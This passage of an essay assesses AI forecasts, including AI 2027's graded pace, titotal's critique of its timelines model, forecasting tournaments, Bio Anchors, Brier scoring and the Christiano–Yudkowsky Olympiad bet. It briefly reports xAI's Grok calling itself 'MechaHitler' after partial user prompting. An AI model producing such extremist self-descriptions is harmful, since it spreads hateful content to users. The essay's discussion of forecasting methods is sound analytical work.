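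They also judged most of the story's descriptions to be on pace. Agents that order a meal or fill in a spreadsheet had appeared and had struggled to find users, as predicted, while coding agents were already changing programmers' work. The race between American companies was closer than in the story, with a lead of zero to two months instead of three to nine. AI 2027 also predicted that chatbots would produce no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The authors named a possible counterexample from July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, though users had partly prompted it. Other descriptions earned little credit. For example, the authors acknowledged that the passage on how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true at publication.

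Lifland and Kokotajlo sorted the 15 quantitative predictions into categories and averaged the categories to get one number. The result was between 58% and 66%, depending on the kind of average, and they announced a pace of roughly 65%. Averaging the predictions individually would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Those figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want that subject to count for nearly half of the result, because they are mostly unsure how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce, and they can measure capability directly.

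This is a sensible reason, but the choice changes the dates a lot. In the story, the take-off from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up all of 2027, so it starts about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. Dividing both intervals by the multiplier gives new dates.

| Pace multiplier | Source | Take-off begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scenario | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
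| 0.84 | Median of the 15 predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.75 | Mean of the 15 predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | The announced figure | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 0.58 | Lowest average of categories | April 2028 | January 2030 |

The same fifteen results can therefore put superintelligence about six months or about two years behind the scenario. The calculation also assumes a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after allowing for this in their statistical model, they moved the take-off to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out any help AI gives to hardware research, which would make the dates earlier.

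Progress in 2025 at 65% of the scenario's pace was a worse result for AI 2027 than for the forecasts Kokotajlo and Lifland actually held. In AI 2027, AI passes the human level around mid-2027, 27 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time was 2028, and mid-2028 was 39 months after publication. Steady progress at 69% of the scenario's pace (27/39) would therefore bring AGI at about his median. Lifland's median of 2031 implies a pace of 36%. By this rough reckoning, progress in 2025 was about as fast as Kokotajlo's median implied and much faster than Lifland's implied. Lifland nevertheless moved his median to a later date during 2025, partly because of errors in the model behind it.

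### The curve that the model did not produce

The time horizon has two grades because of one of those errors. The AI 2027 website illustrated the forecast with a steeply rising curve of the length of tasks AI could complete. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed out that the forecasting model had not produced this curve. Lifland confirmed that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. He then ran the simulations, selected those in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story, and agreed that the published curve did not represent them. By the end of 2025, AI's measured time horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a simulation near the middle of that group, and 0.66 times as fast as in the published curve.

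The fair grade for the public claim is 0.66, because readers in April 2025 saw the published curve, and Kokotajlo later cited a new model's fit to a version of it as weak evidence for the forecast. The 1.04 is a grade for the model. It is a less strict test because the authors chose the trajectory after publishing the forecast. They said their later, improved model would have given a result between the two.

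titotal's larger complaint was about the model itself. In one of its two methods, the forecasters gave a probability of about 40% to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Added together, infinitely many such doublings take only 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, whether AI starts with tasks of 15 minutes or of a nanosecond. When another reader set the starting point to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

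The forecasters preferred their other method, which appeared to rest on a curve fitted to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks. titotal read the code and found that the simulations used dates the forecasters had set by judgement, not the fitted curve. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the fit had informed those judgements and that they were right to adjust it for other considerations, but accepted that they should have made this clearer.

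The AI 2027 team paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes, promised to correct the graph and withdrew one argument for the accelerating curve. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland's revised model had medians of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, and still gave a roughly 25 to 40% chance of them by the end of 2027. The team first said the critique would not significantly move their overall median, but Lifland later thought it plausibly would.

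Their longer defence, AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, answers the charge that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. They argue that the future of AI is inherently harder to understand than the things physicists model, and that combining a model with intuition is better than the alternative, which is intuition alone. They compare their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which prepare the players even though nobody expects the games to predict the war exactly.

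That is a reasonable defence of building the model, but it does not answer another of titotal's objections, which matters more for grading. titotal fitted two curves to METR's past measurements, the accelerating one and a gentler one, and found that they matched the data almost equally well. By 2030 the accelerating curve reaches infinity, while the gentler one reaches tasks of a few months. Lifland argues for acceleration on the grounds that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one day to ten. But no measurement from 2025 tests that argument, and if the two curves run close together through 2025, a multiplier near 1 supports them both.

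### Authors as graders

A few months after the grading, the blog Second Thoughts objected that the announced 65% hid the most important result. AI 2027's plot depends on AI speeding up its own development, and the forecasters had given themselves only 17% on that measure. According to Second Thoughts, the average mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, which are less directly related to what AI can do in the world.

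Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the 17% came mainly from a mistake about the starting point. After they published the scenario, a METR study led them to conclude that AI had been helping programmers less in early 2025 than they had assumed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the scenario had AI making researchers 1.2 times as fast in April 2025 and 1.5 times as fast by the end of the year, but the true figures were 1.0 and 1.25. The speed-up grew by 0.25 instead of the predicted 0.3, which is 83% of the predicted pace. A grader who keeps the mistaken 1.2 as the starting point would calculate growth of only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted pace.

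So the low figure means that AI was further from the speed-up that the plot requires, not that growth was slow, and the authors accepted this as a relevant error. The measure has another weakness. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so the figure for it is an educated guess by the same people whose forecast it is supposed to test.

Even a company's valuation involves some judgement. The scenario had the leading company worth $1 trillion in April 2026. By the time of this exchange, Lifland thought valuations had caught up with the scenario. He relied on the companies' share prices in private markets. A reader who trusted only official figures put OpenAI, the most valuable company, at $852 billion.

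Readers also found omissions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. One pointed out on the AI Futures Project's page that companies in the story use their best model in secret for months, whereas in late 2025 the public seemed to get each new coding model within about a month. One of the authors agreed and admitted forgetting to mention it. Another reader disputed the verdict that AI's ability to help make biological weapons was on track. That verdict was based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions to raise their risk levels, but Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for the stricter level. On the forum LessWrong, a reader noticed that the rigorous grades were all for capabilities and money. Nobody had a way to grade the story's claims about whether its AI was aligned, meaning that it had the goals its makers intended.

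None of this suggests the authors inflated their grade. They chose an average lower than the alternatives and published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result. But by February 2026 both expected AGI well after 2027, so a finding that events were behind the scenario matched what they already believed. An outside grader with no timeline to defend would have been more convincing on the close calls.

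The grade then rose. In July 2026 the authors added a note that newer data pointed to a pace of about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90%, again depending on the measures and the averaging method. But they had changed the measures by August, removing the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one AI had missed on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. They had also split the research speed-up into separate figures for public models and companies' internal ones. Replacing old measures makes sense for tracking how fast AI is moving now, but a count of how often the authors were right has to include the old misses.

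The authors' worst result in August was for public attention to AI, which they had measured with a single survey. The survey showed no increase, but they felt that people were talking about AI far more than a year earlier, and they wondered whether they had chosen the wrong measure. A commenter trusted the survey more than their impression, because people who write about AI mostly meet others who care about it. The authors agreed that a reader with nothing else to go on should trust the survey. They also liked a suggestion to leave public attention out when estimating dates, because the number of people who have heard of AI does not affect how fast it improves. That is a good argument, but leaving it out would also have made their estimated dates earlier. They would have been more convincing if they had decided before seeing the result to grade public attention but not use it to estimate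 dates.

AI 2027 described early 2026 well in its chapter "Coding Automation". The next chapter was less accurate, because China's government apparently did not merge the country's AI projects as predicted. The story has Chinese models about six months behind the American leader, but the gap was about four months on an index of many benchmarks. Security at the leading American companies was worse than in the story.

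Kokotajlo used the new grade as one input to his forecast. A pace of 75% would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and 60% would put it in early 2028. These dates were close to those from three other methods, and he found the agreement encouraging. It would be more encouraging if different people had worked on each method, but he had guessed the inputs to all of them himself. The authors also acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards numbers that confirmed their views.

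A grader can limit this freedom by deciding in advance what would change each verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. Of the essay's eight major predictions, the scorecard lists three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict. Grading each prediction separately doesn't produce a single factor for rescaling the forecast's dates, but it prevents a good result on revenue from offsetting a bad one on something unrelated.

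### Whether a good start says anything about the end

A commenter on Second Thoughts described AI 2027 as two stories joined together. In the first, which runs until early 2027, AI keeps improving much as it had before. In the second, it suddenly takes over most office work. The commenter argued that even if the first story came true, the second might not.

The strength of this objection depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable one view made the result than the other did. Suppose a believer in the scenario gave a 70% chance that AI companies' revenue would grow as fast as it did in 2025, and a sceptic who expected no take-off gave it 50%. The result favours the believer by only 1.4 to 1. If the sceptic had expected the boom to collapse that year and given it 10%, the same result would favour the believer by 7 to 1. An accurate interim prediction is therefore good evidence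 only against people who expected something else, and not against someone who agreed with AI 2027 about 2025 but disagreed about 2027.

Second Thoughts argued that most of the disagreement was of this kind, because people who expect an explosion and those who expect a slower, more complicated path make much the same predictions until strong AGI arrives. Lifland disagreed. He expected a good deal of useful evidence before then, though he worried that people would fail to change their minds because none of it would be decisive.

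Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a reason for his worry. In a survey, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone can expect scores to rise rapidly and still have a long timeline, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of the ability to do real work. Epoch AI names this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize, and no benchmark result can settle it.

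In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that even by the end of 2026 they would struggle to be highly confident about whether a take-off would begin in 2027. In their 10 November update, Lifland and his colleagues nevertheless wrote that an intelligence explosion in 2027 looked likely, and named METR's report on Anthropic as the largest single influence on that forecast.

### The persuasion tournament

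The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, offers a more general test of whether people who are right early are also worth following on distant questions. Its 169 participants included specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about humanity's survival to 2100, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

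By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the short-term questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
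| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by far more. Each of the four results favours the specialists by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The results are not independent, because they all reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. Their combined ratio therefore lies somewhere between that of a single result and the roughly 65 to 1 obtained by multiplying all four, probably much nearer the low end.

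The specialists did not keep this advantage on other subjects. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the specialists were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. People who expect fast change will look like good forecasters only in fields that change fast, so their record depends heavily on which questions come due first.

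The institute then compared each person's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not differ noticeably in their views about the dangers of this century. On this evidence, knowing who did best on the questions for 2025 does not settle the argument about existential risk.

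The questions were a poor test of the relevant skill, which weakens the result. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Forecasters could therefore score well partly by expecting little to happen. Such a score doesn't show whether they would notice in time that a trend was about to break, and the argument about AI is largely about such a break.

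*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking accuracy on questions that settle soon, but treats how to extend this to distant questions as an unsolved problem. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and specialists put it at 9%, so if he does, the result will count 9 to 1 in the specialists' favour. Unlike the benchmark scores, this question is close to what the two groups really disagree about.

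### A forecast for the 2050s

Commentators are already judging one forecast whose main date is decades away. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a report known as Biological Anchors, which put AGI most likely in the 2050s. By 2022 Cotra's own median estimate had moved to 2040. Scott Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that the report's date was about twenty years too late, even though most of its assumptions had turned out to be right.

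Cotra reasoned that AI improves mainly because developers use more computation to train it. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had needed about 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations. Nobody knew how many AGI would need, so Cotra took several guesses from biology, called "anchors", and averaged them. One was based on the assumption that AGI would need about as much computing capacity as the human brain. The highest, 10<sup>45</sup> operations, was an estimate of all the computation done by animal brains throughout evolution. Cotra then estimated how fast *effective compute* (the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it) was growing, and worked out when it would reach the required level.

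Alexander gives the report credit for much of this. AI did improve through vast spending on data centres, and Cotra predicted both the spending and the price of computation fairly well. The strange anchors mattered little because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, leaving an average near the most plausible guess. Alexander is unsure whether this was good design or luck.

The largest error was in *algorithmic progress*, the yearly gain in efficiency from better methods. Cotra put it at about 30% a year, and later data from Epoch AI put it at about 200%. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7 times a year, not 3.6 times. Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. In a simplified calculation starting from 2020, growth of 3.6 times a year covers that distance in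 about 22 years, by 2042, and growth of 10.7 times covers it in about 12 years, by 2032. Correcting only algorithmic progress gives growth of about 8.3 times a year and a date of 2033, so that error accounts for most of the difference. The full models are more complicated but show the same pattern. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which added AI's contribution to its own development, gave 2043, and with Epoch AI's figures it gives 2030.

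Cotra had taken the low number mainly from a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. She reduced it further because researchers can improve more easily on a narrow test than on general intelligence. Later research showed that progress looks much slower on an easy task, where people have already found most of the savings, than at the frontier. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model, and a blogger called Nostalgebraist complained at the time that she had spent her effort on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the model for treating algorithmic progress as a single fixed value, which made its range of dates too narrow. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early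 as the median forecast of 2026.

The most prominent critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI. He considered the whole method mistaken, because he distrusted the biological anchors and expected researchers to find a new approach to AI that would make calculations about the old one irrelevant. When pressed to say whether the report's dates were too early or too late, he said too late. Alexander finds that the new approach has not appeared and that progress has been smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if the existing approach would take until the 2050s, people would probably find a faster one first. AGI would therefore come sooner than Cotra thought whether or not the existing approach worked quickly, and Alexander considers that reasoning sound.

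Of these verdicts, only the one on algorithmic progress is final. The rate between 2020 and 2025 has been measured, and Cotra's estimate of it was wrong whatever happens later. The date of AGI is still unknown. When Alexander calls the 2050s implausible, he is comparing an old forecast with newer ones, which could also be wrong. If progress stalls and AGI arrives in 2052, Cotra's median will have been very accurate, even though it relied on a wrong estimate of algorithmic progress.

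A reader who debated this with Yudkowsky online defended Cotra on similar grounds. Forecasts can be too early as well as too late, the reader argued, and some of the most prominent sources on AI, including Anthropic, Aschenbrenner and AI 2027, had drawn attention to dates around 2027. If those dates prove much too early, Cotra would in this reader's view deserve credit for having argued against them. The reader also denied that Yudkowsky had merely professed ignorance. Yudkowsky had bet the economist Bryan Caplan that the world would end by 2030, and had suggested in public that young children might not live to see kindergarten. The reader took this to imply a median of about 2028 to 2030, and thought an AI able to destroy humanity was about as likely to come after 2037 as before. If it came after, Yudkowsky's implied forecast would turn out worse than Cotra's explicit one.

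The defence is fair, but the credit depends on an outcome that nobody knows yet. Suppose Cotra's report gave AGI a 10% chance by 2032 and someone with a short timeline gave it 60%. The result will count 6 to 1 against the report if AGI arrives by then, and 2.25 to 1 in its favour (0.9 / 0.4) if it doesn't. Nobody can do the same calculation for Yudkowsky without inventing the probabilities, because he never published any.

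## Comparing rivals through shared questions and bets

Rivals in a survey or bet answer the same question, which makes them easier to compare than Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The comparison can still mislead if one side answered later and knew more, or if the questions happen to suit one side.

### The Brier score

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. The score is the average penalty over all the questions, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

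For example, at the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked people how likely OpenAI was to raise each of three official ratings of its models' dangers during 2025. Epoch AI reports the median answers. OpenAI raised all three ratings.

| Danger | Median forecast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60% | 0.40² = 0.16 |
| AI acting autonomously | 65% | 0.35² = 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 30% | 0.70² = 0.49 |
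| Average | | 0.26 |

This is slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although two of the three medians were on the right side of 50%. The median answer to a fourth question, about AI's persuasiveness, was 40%, but nobody could score it because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. If OpenAI had kept the category and not changed its rating, the average would have been 0.23, which is better than answering 50% every time. Three or four questions are far too few to rank anybody.

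Like the logarithmic score, the Brier score rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. It penalizes extreme mistakes less, because the penalty can never exceed 1. Someone who gave a 1% chance to an event that happened gets 0.98, and someone who gave it 0.1% gets 0.998. The logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9. The Brier score therefore hardly separates forecasters who disagree about whether a dramatic event was unlikely or nearly impossible.

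Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, used the score to compare those predictions with those of Polymarket, a betting market, on 16 US Senate races. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives the superforecasters 0.086 and the market 0.101, assuming the Democrat won the undecided Alaska race. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130, so the result of one race could worsen the superforecasters' average score by a quarter.

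The superforecasters' lead over the market came mostly from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, which account for about 0.011 of the 0.015 difference. Democrats won all three, and in each the superforecasters had given the Democrat a higher chance than the market had. Republican wins there would have reversed the ranking. Sixteen races on one night are therefore much weaker evidence than 16 unrelated questions would be, and questions about AI that all depend on the same few models have the same weakness.

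### Forecasts for 2025

The questions about OpenAI's ratings were part of a larger survey, which 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. As a group they expected fast progress, and half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

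| Question about the end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
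| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The respondents did well on benchmarks, apart from Cybench. Some of them had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these might bring unwelcome scrutiny. Their largest errors were on revenue, which they underestimated, and public concern, which they overestimated. Part of the revenue error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 number for OpenAI. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would give at most $19.2 billion even from the corrected figure, but it grew about 4.8 times.

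The medians combine answers from people who had different information. On 20 December, three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 72%. A forecast of 40% on FrontierMath therefore implied a twentyfold rise if made in early December, but less than a doubling if made in January. A fair ranking of the forecasters would have to separate those who answered before the announcement from those who answered after it.

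Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. After a year, the second group had done slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the results gave no reason to prefer either timeline.

### The LEAP panel and Todd's ranking

The Forecasting Research Institute set up a longer comparison in 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute recruited 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and is questioning them roughly every month for three years. Superforecasters also answer, as do about 1,400 members of the public, whom Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes as especially engaged.

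Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. In March of that year, he had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics had accused him of believing the hype. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews his forecasts and other people's. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he had predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early.

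Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both questions. But his FrontierMath forecast was lower than the one AI Digest's readers had made some eight months earlier. They predicted 40% for the end of 2025, and he predicted 32% for a year later. He blames two mistakes. He thought the faster progress since 2024 might slow towards the old rate, and he treated every percentage point as an equal step, although going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

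In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd also counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, although it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

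The order of the panel's groups is based on their answers to the same questions with fixed dates. The company heads' place in that order is based on their public remarks, which are much weaker evidence because the heads chose what to predict and when, rarely gave a probability, and were often ambiguous. Dario Amodei's forecast about code fits Todd's rule if he meant code at Anthropic, where the change he predicted within three to six months took less than eleven, but it fits much less well if he meant code written by all programmers.

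The order of the groups may also change. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had also underestimated AI the most in the 2022 persuasion tournament, but by spring 2026 they no longer expected slower progress than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for the length of software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of that year. The record was 1.5 hours when the questions went out on 20 April. Superforecasters' median forecast was 3.5 hours, the experts' was 3.4 and the public's was 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. Superforecasters expected the figure to reach eight hours in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2037.

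Readers can mistake a shared question for a different one. The institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. The experts' average was 23%, which the first version of the report presented as a 23% probability of rapid progress. That was a mistake, because an expert could be certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose that scenario, and so be certain that most of the panel will not. titotal, the physicist who had examined AI 2027's model, objected, and the comments under *Introducing LEAP* record the correction.

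### What the questions leave out

Most of Todd's examples concern benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, where AI advanced faster than nearly everyone expected. He also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by late 2026. A ranking based on growth and employment questions would look quite different.

Suppose a cautious forecaster gives every dramatic outcome a 30% chance, and a bold one gives it 60%. Their Brier penalties are 0.49 and 0.16 on questions where the dramatic outcome happens, and 0.09 and 0.36 where it doesn't. The bold forecaster wins if the dramatic outcome happens on more than 45% of the questions, and loses if it happens on fewer. Whoever picks the questions can therefore decide who wins, and someone picking them in October 2026 already knows how many had dramatic outcomes.

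LEAP has one question that falls between AI benchmarks and economy-wide measures. According to Wladawsky-Berger, experts expected the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI to rise from about 4% in November 2024 to 18% in 2030. Growth at a constant percentage rate would put the share at a little over 5% at the end of 2025. Todd puts the actual share at 5.7%, compared with a typical forecast of 4% for that date. AI again exceeded forecasts, but by a much smaller margin than on FrontierMath.

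Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI becomes impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI found that the AI 2025 results mostly fitted this, except for revenue, which was almost twice what even these enthusiasts had expected. But revenue measures what customers spend on AI, and they may spend well before they get more done. To settle the argument about usefulness, a survey would need to ask about output and jobs at dates late enough for the two sides to expect different answers, since most people on both sides expected little change in 2025 and 2026.

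### Forecasts about the Millennium Prize problems

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd reports that their median estimate was about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Other people had forecast much the same event in different words.

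| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | AI solves a problem of this rank | Median about 2054 |
| 17 Metaculus users | AI, working independently, settles one, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median December 2035 |
| LEAP experts | AI solves one or substantially helps, by 2040 | 60% |
| Todd | AI solves one by December 2027 | 7% |

The 60% comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and the median of 2035 comes from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024). We can't tell from the table how much of the gap between the groups reflects different opinions and how much reflects different wording. "Substantially helps" is a lower bar than "solves", and the Metaculus users also had to allow for the time a journal takes. Under the Metaculus rules, a proof found in 2026 might not count until 2027 or later.

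If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, Brier penalties can be calculated directly for two of these forecasts: 0.86 (0.93²) for Todd and 0.16 (0.40²) for the LEAP experts, who had an easier event and a later deadline. The Metaculus users had put 26.5% on the years before 2030, so their forecast looks a good deal better than a median of 2035 suggests. Scoring the AI researchers would require the probability they gave to 2026, which a median doesn't reveal. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that in earlier rounds of the survey, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst then fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves, and both steps involved judgement. A researcher who said 10% by 2034 and 50% by 2054 might have given 2026 a chance of 5% or of almost nothing, depending on the curve, so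 a precise score would partly reflect the analyst's choices.

The same series of surveys shows how much forecasts depend on when researchers are asked. In 2016 the typical researcher expected AI to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 2066. In 2022 the typical answer from a new sample was 2037. The 2016 medians looked well calibrated when Alexander graded them, but he found the 2022 medians far too late. Nine milestones came before their median dates and none came after. ChatGPT met five of them three months after the 2022 survey ended, though researchers had expected those five to take four to ten years. In the six years between the surveys, the typical date for a milestone had moved about three years later. Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a delay that sounded reasonable, such as five or ten years, and would have chosen much the same delay whenever they were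 asked, a habit that happened to give good dates in 2016.

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong to dismiss it, and Schmidt deserves credit, but how much depends on how many other bold predictions Schmidt made and how they turned out. Unlike a collection of striking remarks, a survey records everyone's misses.

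### One bit of evidence

Unlike survey respondents, two people who bet against each other choose the question together. Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky made such a bet, staking credibility rather than money, after a long argument in November 2021 about how suddenly AI would advance. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes the question they chose, which was whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025, within the usual time limits. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano took as 16%.

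Christiano measured the stakes in *bits*, where one bit is a factor of two in the likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky gave an AI gold medal a probability of 0.16 and Christiano gave it 0.08, so a gold would be one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky. A reader who had trusted them equally would move to 67:33 in Yudkowsky's favor. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1. That is an eighth of a bit for Christiano, and the same reader would move only to 52:48 in his favor.

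In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal, and Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won.

Yudkowsky was less wrong than Christiano, but he had still thought a gold medal unlikely. In an online market on the same question, one trader reported pushing the price down from 58% to 40% because they thought it was far too high. A forecast of 40% would have scored over two bits better than Christiano's and over one bit better than Yudkowsky's, but a bet compares only the people who take part in it.

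Christiano also wrote in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt take-off from 30% to perhaps 50%. He noted that the bet would not test, among other things, whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been working on theorem-proving. He gave an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and said he would change his mind somewhat less if one won gold without solving it. This is what happened, since neither system solved the sixth problem. He earned no credit for the 4% forecast because Yudkowsky had never given his own probability for it.

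One reader thought even one bit was far too much. Neither man had spent long on the question, so the result was weak evidence about whose general picture of AI was right, and this reader would have given Yudkowsky about 5% more weight, not 100%. Christiano largely agreed. The factor of two is correct for the two numbers, but each man's number was only loosely connected to his theory. It was also unclear beforehand how much a gold medal would show about AI. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* warned that a specialised system might win gold by brute force if none of that year's problems needed much creativity.

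### A victory declared too soon

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI would learn to draw what people asked for. Image generators at the time could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but they tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when asked to put it on the fox. Alexander thought slightly better language models would fix this, while Vitor thought it might take an AI with a real understanding of the world.

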